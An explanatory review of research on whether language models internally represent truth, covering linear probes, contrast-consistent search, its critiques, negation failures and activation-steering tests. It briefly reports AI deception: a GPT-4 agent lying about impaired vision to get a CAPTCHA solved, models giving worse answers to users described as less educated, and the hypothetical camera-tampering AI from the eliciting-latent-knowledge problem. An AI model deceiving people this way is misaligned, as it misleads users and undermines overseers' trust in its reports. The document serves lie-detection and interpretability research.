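# Do language models hold internal representations of truth?

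## What it means for a language model to represent truth

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since about 2022, researchers have searched these models for an internal record of truth, meaning a pattern in the numbers a model computes that differs between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Egypt", regardless of what the model writes next. They have found patterns that separate true statements from false ones, often very well, but they disagree about what those patterns represent.

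The question matters in practice because a model that writes something false may lack the right answer, or may have it and write the falsehood anyway. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite two cases in which models apparently knew the truth but said something false. In one, assistants gave more false answers after a prompt that described the user as less educated. In the other, an agent running on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent's private notes included the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot". Without such notes, a reader of the final text may be unable to tell a lie from a mistake.

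Discussions often conflate four claims that each need separate evidence. The first is that a classifier can use a model's internal state to tell whether a statement is true. The second is that the feature the classifier detects is truth or knowledge, rather than something that merely correlates with truth in the test data. The third is that this feature is general and the model uses it. The fourth is that the feature reveals whether the model is lying.

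### Activations, probes and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and runs every token's list through a small neural network. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The lists at every layer and token are the model's activations. Because information moves only forward through the text, the end of a sentence is the natural place to look for a representation of whether the whole sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark use the activations at the closing punctuation mark.

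A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the text. It receives only the activations, never the words. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold. Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the idea (the values here are invented):

| Statement | True? | First number | Second number | Score (2 × first + second) |
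| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo is in Japan | yes | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Toronto is in Canada | yes | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Chicago is in Canada | no | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | no | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Neither number alone separates the true statements from the false ones, because Hanoi has a higher first number than Toronto, and Chicago has a higher second number than Tokyo. The weighted sum does separate them, with a threshold such as 5. On a graph, the points that score exactly 5 form a straight line between the true statements and the false ones. The truth direction of this toy model is at right angles to that line, and points further along it have higher scores.

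Suppose that "Denver is in Vietnam" is at (2, 3), which gives it a score of 7. Two true and three false statements make six pairs, and the probe ranks the true statement higher in five of them. In the sixth, it ranks the false statement about Denver above the true one about Toronto. The usual measure of such probes, AUROC, is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, which here is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes comparisons easy, but it does not show where to set one.

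A high AUROC shows that a probe can tell from the activations which statements are true, but not that the model uses that information. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the difference with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A relative who bets against every tip will forecast well using only the uncle's advice, but the uncle believes his own bad predictions and buys stocks based on them. A probe is like the relative because it is trained to turn whatever the activations contain into correct answers. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

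### Truth, knowledge, belief and honesty

Whether a statement is true depends on the world, so "Denver is in Vietnam" is false whatever a model computes. A belief is what a system takes to be true, and it can be wrong. Philosophers usually take knowledge to require at least a true belief that is not just a lucky one, but researchers who work on probes often use the word to mean only that the right answer is somewhere inside the model. A speaker is honest when it says what it believes, whether or not the belief is true, so a model lies when it states something it believes is false.

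*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. The test gives the model a prompt that creates pressure to lie, then asks about the same proposition three times without that pressure. It treats the unpressured answers as evidence of the model's belief, and the honesty score depends on whether the pressured answer agrees with that belief.

The distinction between truth and belief matters when a model learns a common misconception. One widely used set of test statements includes "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which Levinstein and Herrmann note is not unambiguously true. A model that learned this from its training text and repeats it is being honest, but its belief is doubtful and does not count as knowledge. A probe for truth should score the sentence low, and a probe for belief should score it high. Both probes would give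 similar scores to sentences about the locations of cities, so researchers cannot use such sentences to tell which probe they have built. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own data, which consists of simple, uncontroversial statements, does not allow them to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

A model may also say something false because it was told to. For example, when asked to answer incorrectly what country Paris is in, it may say Egypt. If it has beliefs at all, it presumably believes that Paris is in France, so by the definition above it has lied, although it has deceived nobody. Marks and Tegmark class this as compliance and exclude it from their study. A lie detector trained on such examples may learn to detect obedience to the instruction instead of lying.

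Fiction raises the question of whose belief is at issue. If a model writes a story in which a sea captain insists that the Earth is flat, the statement is false and the captain believes it, but the model is not lying, just as a novelist would not be. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, observes that a model uses the same process to complete a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" and one about Frodo Baggins's return with "the Shire", although only the first is a fact about the real world. A probe might therefore respond to what is true in the story or what the speaker believes, rather than what is true in the real world. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probes' outputs often shifted even with context that should not have affected whether the sentence was true.

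A mismatch between a model's output and a probe's classification is weak evidence that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) sorts such mismatches into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity, and only deception resembles lying.

The wider problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get a model to report what it has worked out when people cannot check the report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If its plan involves tampering with the camera, the predicted footage looks fine, but the model must have taken the tampering into account to predict it. Training on cases that people can check may not help, because in those cases a reporter that translates the model's own understanding gives the same answers as one that imitates what a human would conclude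 from the footage.

### Four standards for a belief

Researchers looking for beliefs in a language model need a way to recognise them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal pattern counts as a belief to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that a probe's verdicts are mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. A probe passes if it marks "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Penguins can fly" false, and does the same across a large set of similar sentences. It fails if it does no better than chance. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with sentences about whether it is raining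 rather than about monetary policy. The drawback is that researchers must already know the answers. They cannot test "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and among the settled statements that remain, truth coincides with being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists.

A coherent representation of truth assigns the same truth value to sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It also assigns opposite values to a sentence and its negation, which early probes failed to do, and stays consistent for sentences joined by "and" or "or". A representation fails this standard if it implies that the model believes seven is larger than two but disbelieves that two is smaller than or equal to seven. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true, and contrast-consistent search, a method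 for training probes without labels, relies on this. But a representation of what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent, so coherence alone cannot identify truth. Perfect coherence is also an unreasonable requirement, since people do not achieve it either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' measured beliefs showed little exact probabilistic coherence, though modest adjustments were generally enough to make them coherent.

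Uniformity requires that one way of decoding truth work across subjects. A direction found with statements about cities passes if it also separates true from false statements about plants. A direction fails if it works only for comparisons of numbers, or if its true and false ends swap places from one subject to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the convenience of the people doing the measuring. A model could track truth differently in different subjects and still, in some sense, have beliefs. But nobody could then read off its belief on a subject where the right answer is unknown, which is where a reading would be most useful.

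The uncle's relative fails the standard of use. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example of passing it, a researcher tells a model that it is raining and asks it to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation. If it still recommends the umbrella, the test gives no evidence that it was. The test is hard to extend beyond simple cases because a researcher has to know what the model is trying to do to predict how its output should change. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

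### Whether a next-word predictor can have beliefs

Some critics doubt that any pattern inside a language model could count as a representation of truth. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model by itself does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. He distinguished knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and said that a model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Emily Bender and colleagues had made a similar case in 2021, calling language models "stochastic parrots". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) likewise argues that because developers train models to predict tokens, any beliefs the models have are about statistical correlations between tokens.

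Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this objection confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. This example is slightly loaded, since nobody doubted that the investor had beliefs. Their later comparison with evolution is better. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, not truth, yet humans came to track the truth on some subjects. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict what people write.

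That shows only that language models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann grant that accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some environments, and that in others selection works against forming beliefs. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". They also leave part of the objection unanswered, because a sceptic can still say that the internal variables are not about the world. Only research into what those variables track could answer that.

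The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading of his earlier paper as saying that models cannot have beliefs. His claim was about when the word "belief" applies without caveats. It fits a passive predictor badly and a system that can retrieve web pages or run code better. It would fit better still for a robot that could go and check whether a pot is full of water.

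*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) has since looked for beliefs in how models behave. The study took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown outcomes. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about every case, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. For the best models, this result counts against Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt that behaviour alone would yield stable beliefs. It does not show where the belief is represented in the activations.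 It also leaves open whether the belief belongs to the underlying model or to a single running instance. The inferred beliefs changed as a model reasoned, and Smolin and Wilder think it will sometimes be useful to attribute them to the instance instead of the model.

### Sentences that no probe can get right

Even a probe that met all four standards would misclassify at least one sentence. Jansma proves this in *Truth is not a direction* with a sentence about the probe: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence is false because it misdescribes the output. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true because it describes the output correctly. The probe is wrong in both cases. The argument works in any language that can describe the probe and its outputs, including English. It is a version of the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem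 that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own complete truth predicate.

Allowing truth scores between 0 and 1 only partly resolves the liar paradox. "This sentence is not true" can consistently have a score of 0.5, because its score x must satisfy x = 1 − x. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" brings the paradox back, because any score of 0.5 or more makes it false and any lower score makes it true.

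Jansma also tried the attack on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a probe trained on 120 labelled sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, with an AUROC of 0.98, and its only errors were in arithmetic. Its scores on the paradoxical sentences varied widely. The probe classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone does not explain the variation.

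The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. The proof doesn't depend on directions, or even on neural networks, since a human fact-checker would have the same problem with "The fact-checker will mark this sentence false". It also doesn't rule out a probe that is right about all ordinary factual statements that don't mention the probe, such as "Tokyo is in Japan". Jansma accepts this and notes that mathematics has worked well enough despite the undefinability of truth.

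## Can a model's knowledge be found from logical consistency alone?

Coherence is an attractive test for questions that people cannot answer, because it needs no correct answers to compare against. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using coherence to find truth in a model's activations with no labels at all. Their argument has three premises:

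- Language models represent whether statements are true, because truth is useful for many tasks.
- This representation obeys negation, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to a clear question add up to one.
- Few other features inside a model obey negation.

If all this is right, a search for something in the activations that obeys negation should find the model's knowledge.

### How contrast-consistent search works

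Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. A researcher writes each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations at the last token of each text. One text in each contrast pair is true, but CCS does not use labels showing which one.

The texts also differ in their last word. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give opposite scores to the two halves of every pair, so it would be perfectly consistent under negation without tracking truth. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No".

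A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

- consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, which the confidence loss penalizes. The confidence loss alone would not be enough either, since a probe could make it zero by giving 0 to everything.

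Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a total loss of 0.25. CCS then averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", which are 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The average is 0.85, so it predicts "yes".

CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes", because a probe that had every answer backwards could have just as low a loss. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. This uses the labels, though only for a single choice. They also describe a method without labels, which joins one statement from each group with "and". The combined statement must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

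### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive and choosing the likelier end of a story. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each of the two options was chosen half the time, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It was more accurate than the model's own answers for T5 (71.5% compared with 58.8%) but less accurate for RoBERTa (62.1% compared with 64.3%).

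In a second test, closer to the purpose of the method, Burns and colleagues started the prompt with a series of absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, hoping that the models would go on answering badly. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is thin evidence that knowledge survives in the activations when the output is wrong. Most of the other models were hardly affected. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had much the same effect as absurd ones, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the text was unusual rather than because the answers were wrong. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA was probed. In the part that produces the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

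Probes trained on one dataset usually worked on others. CCS trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may have a general representation of truth. The result at least rules out the possibility that the probe had only picked up a quirk of one dataset.

### Other features that obey negation

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked the premise that few other features obey negation. Their first theorem says that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect CCS loss. Pick a feature h, such as whether a question mentions an animal, with h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it does not. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h and substitute:

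- consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0, because one of the two is always 0
- prediction = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to "Are cats mammals?" depends only on whether the question mentions an animal.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the change replaces both of its probabilities with one minus their value. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum is still 0.1 away from one. The theorem needs a slightly corrected confidence loss, because the original favours low probabilities for no good reason.

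These results show that the loss does not distinguish knowledge from other features, but they do not show that CCS will find the wrong feature in practice. CCS uses a linear probe, which can compute only a weighted sum of the activations, and a direction that represented only "mentions an animal" would give both halves of a pair the same score. The probe in the proof has to score "Yes" texts high if there is an animal and "No" texts high if there is not. Up to a change of sign, this is the exclusive-or of the feature and the answer "Yes" (whether exactly one of the two is present). A weighted sum can compute that only if the model's activations already contain the combination, and whether they do is an empirical question.

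### Distracting the probes

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of half their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, at random. They trained 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed".

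How can a linear probe do this, when both halves of a pair end in the same random word? Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, trace it to the normalisation. Suppose that along some direction the gap between "positive" and "negative" answers is a little wider in texts with "Banana" (the values here are invented):

| Random word | Answer | Activation | Average for that answer | After normalisation |
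| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | positive | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Banana | negative | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | positive | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | negative | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

Normalisation removes most of the gap, but the remainder has opposite signs in the two halves of each pair, as negation requires. Which half is positive depends on the random word. A probe along this direction can therefore have a very low loss even if its output is unrelated to the reviews.

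Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so the second experiment used a stated opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note in a footnote that the probe may not track Alice's beliefs, since it could just detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer.

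The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the examples that came first, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. This is the best evidence that CCS can pick up a simulated character's view, but other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

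In a fourth experiment, which had no planted distraction, Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They found that probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. They argue that the instruction should not affect a method that detects knowledge. This is debatable, because the instruction may change what the model computes as it reads, and Burns and colleagues had said that CCS needs a model that is actively evaluating whether the text is true. On a similar dataset, Laurito and colleagues found that probes trained with labels had an accuracy of 0.81 with or without the instruction, while the accuracy of an unsupervised method rose from 0.66 to 0.79 with it. So the information was there either way, and the instruction made it easier to find without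 labels.

### What drives the results

CCS is only slightly more accurate than a method that does not use consistency, which suggests that consistency is not the main reason CCS works. Burns and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the two halves of their contrast pairs. PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons argued from these figures in 2023 that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and that its special loss adds little. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

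They go too far, though, in saying that PCA ignores consistency entirely. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so, as Laurito and colleagues show, the variance of their difference is:

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the activations are far from the centre, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore optimises for much the same thing as CCS.

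Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two losses separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS does well. With only the confidence loss, average accuracy was between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency loss, it was between 60% and 70%. Logical consistency alone is a poor guide because activations barely vary along many directions. Along these directions, both probabilities are close to 0.5 and so add up to about one regardless of the text. The confidence loss moves the probe away from these directions and towards prominent ones. CCS works when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, but can fail otherwise.

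### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distractions before training. They average the two halves of each pair, which should cancel out anything about which half is true, and group the pairs by what is left. They then normalise each group separately. In the table above, "Banana" and "Shed" texts would form separate groups and each activation would equal its group's average, so the misleading remainder would vanish. When the prompts contained random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. When the prompts contained Alice's stated opinion, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.77. The method made almost no difference to the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues say it does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

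Schouten and Bloem instead look for every direction along which the two halves of a pair tend to cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary. This problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights, and the method ranks the directions by score. On the Amazon reviews, one direction scored far above the rest. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday cause and effect where CCS does little better than chance, two stood out. Judging by the examples at its extremes, the first seemed to be about whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, so it was probably closer to truth.

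Another hidden requirement is that the data be balanced between correct answers. Burns and colleagues used equal numbers of each, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without this balance. If the right answer is nearly always "Yes", then nearly all "Yes" answers are true and nearly all "No" answers are false, so when normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", it also removes the difference between true and false. Researchers who cannot answer the questions may not know whether their data are balanced.

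A more modest use of contrast is to find what is *not* part of a model's judgment. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, used labels to train a probe on prompts that asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when the prompt asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. They then found, without labels, the few directions in which activations for the same input differed most under different instructions, and removed those directions from the probe. This raised the AUROC to 0.802.

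### Are there only a few candidates?

In a 2022 post, Burns accepted that some other features would behave like truth, but expected them to be few enough that researchers could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's knowledge. Fabien Roger's 2023 work supports the claim that other such features exist, since he built several different probes that all had a low CCS loss and high accuracy. The ranked list from Schouten and Bloem is a step towards listing the features and identifying the right one.

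Farquhar and colleagues reply that the list of candidates could be very long. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs would obey negation, and probably any other rule of logic that researchers added. Their experiments do not establish this, because a character described in the prompt differs from a standing representation of, say, what astrologers believe. But even if there were only two candidates, the model's own view and the view of well-informed people, a researcher would have to choose between them on exactly the questions where no labels exist. The same difficulty is central to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

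### Consistency among a model's own answers

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues (2025) look for consistency in a model's answers instead of its activations. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole dataset. It scores a set highly if the model can predict each label from all the others, and subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true.

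The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and sometimes if the score goes down, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

This method reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on the correct labels. On checking solutions to school maths problems, it reached 77.0%, compared with 67.0% for CCS. These are large improvements, though the comparison somewhat favours the new method because it retrains the whole model, while CCS trains only a small probe. Explicit logic again mattered less than one might expect, since removing the penalty for contradictions made the TruthfulQA results only moderately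 worse.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such gains. Coherent labels are the ones that take the least information to describe, given what the model learned in its original training. Preferring them guards against overfitting, much as preferring simple theories does, so coherent answers tend to be more accurate. But a widespread mistake can also be easy to describe, so coherent labels can still be wrong.

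Wen and colleagues say their method addresses the problem raised by Farquhar and colleagues, because it requires labels to be predictable from one another as well as logically consistent. I doubt this is enough.

Labels that followed what most people believe would also be predictable from one another. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that the method did not find such labels, because labels that followed popular misconceptions would have scored badly on it. But the test has been public since 2021, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether its answers were in the model's training data. They also show that the method depends on how prominent a concept is. When they secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

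Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether prominent distractions also mislead newer methods. Instead of the full search, they used a procedure that needs less computation and that earlier work had found to be about as accurate. It repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. When they added a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

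They also used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better. The model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, and may not have known whether many of the statements were true, which would partly explain the failure. Whatever the cause, a researcher without correct labels would find the failure hard to spot, because the answers would still be confident and consistent.

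## Is there a general truth direction, and does the model use it?

Training a probe on correct labels rules out features such as Alice's opinion, which do not match the labels, but the probe may still find a feature that matches truth only on the kind of statement in the training set. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes made of small neural networks could use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, even on topics absent from the probes' training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30b and tested them on sentences containing "not".

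### The negation failure

The rebuilt probes classified 81 to 83% of statements about science correctly, depending on the layer, after training only on other topics. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%. About half of these sentences were true, so random guessing would have been more accurate. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%.

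Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something other than truth that correlates with it in sentences without negation. One of their candidates is "true and contains no negation", but a probe for that would mark all negated sentences false and score about 50% on them. A score below 50% suggests a feature that tends to give the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". How strongly the words are associated would be such a feature, since "earth" and "orbit the sun" are a familiar combination with or without "not".

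### Simple statements and where their truth is stored

Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of numbers, then added negations and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find where a model might store a statement's truth, researchers wrote a prompt that labels "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" TRUE and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" FALSE, then asks for the label of "The city of Chicago is in Canada". In a second version, Toronto replaces Chicago, which makes the last statement true. They saved the activations from the Toronto version, then ran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding saved one. If this made TRUE more likely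 relative to FALSE, the saved activation carried information that affected the answer.

Replacing activations mattered in three places: at the city's name, where they probably represent which city it is; at the last word and full stop of the statement; and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer. Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement.

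Their preferred probe subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. In the invented city example, the true statements average (2, 3) and the false ones (1, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 2.5). Using 1 and 2.5 as weights gives scores of 8 for Tokyo, 11 for Toronto, 7.5 for Chicago and −3 for Hanoi. These weights separate true from false statements as well as the earlier weights of 2 and 1 did, so accuracy alone cannot show which direction the model uses.

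The usual alternative, logistic regression, chooses whatever weights classify the training statements best. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the probe to cancel the interference, which can move it away from the direction along which truth itself varies. For bell-shaped data with the same spread in both classes, Marks and Tegmark prove that the two methods are related as follows:

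- difference in means: μ⁺ − μ⁻
- logistic regression: Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within each class.

Probes transferred better between datasets in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion model, the direction from false to true statements was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion model it was the same for both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found more consistent truth directions in more capable models, especially for negated statements, and no consistent direction in some models.

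### True or merely likely?

Training gives a language model an obvious reason to represent how likely a text is, and true sentences are often more likely than false ones. Negation can reverse this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that would make the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the text's log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for plain statements about Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions.

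A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore do badly on the negated statements. Marks and Tegmark built such a probe by training it on ordinary text ending in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. It did well on plain Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. The probes trained on true and false statements must have detected more than likelihood.

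Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest how a next-word predictor could learn to represent truth. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helped the model predict what came next, and it learned to separate them linearly. A feature learned this way might track whether a text comes from a reliable source, which is close to whether a statement is true but not the same.

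### Changing the activations

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the directions. They took false statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" and added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled to turn an average false statement into an average true one by the probe's measure. The prompt asked for a label, and they recorded D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect is:

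(D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D averages 0.7 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.4. The effect is then 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled the shifted false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. A corresponding calculation measures the opposite change, subtracting the direction from true statements.

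| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

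On the smaller model, difference in means had a much larger effect than the other two methods, although all three classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A direction learned from statements about cities changed the model's judgments about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses something shared between the two subjects.

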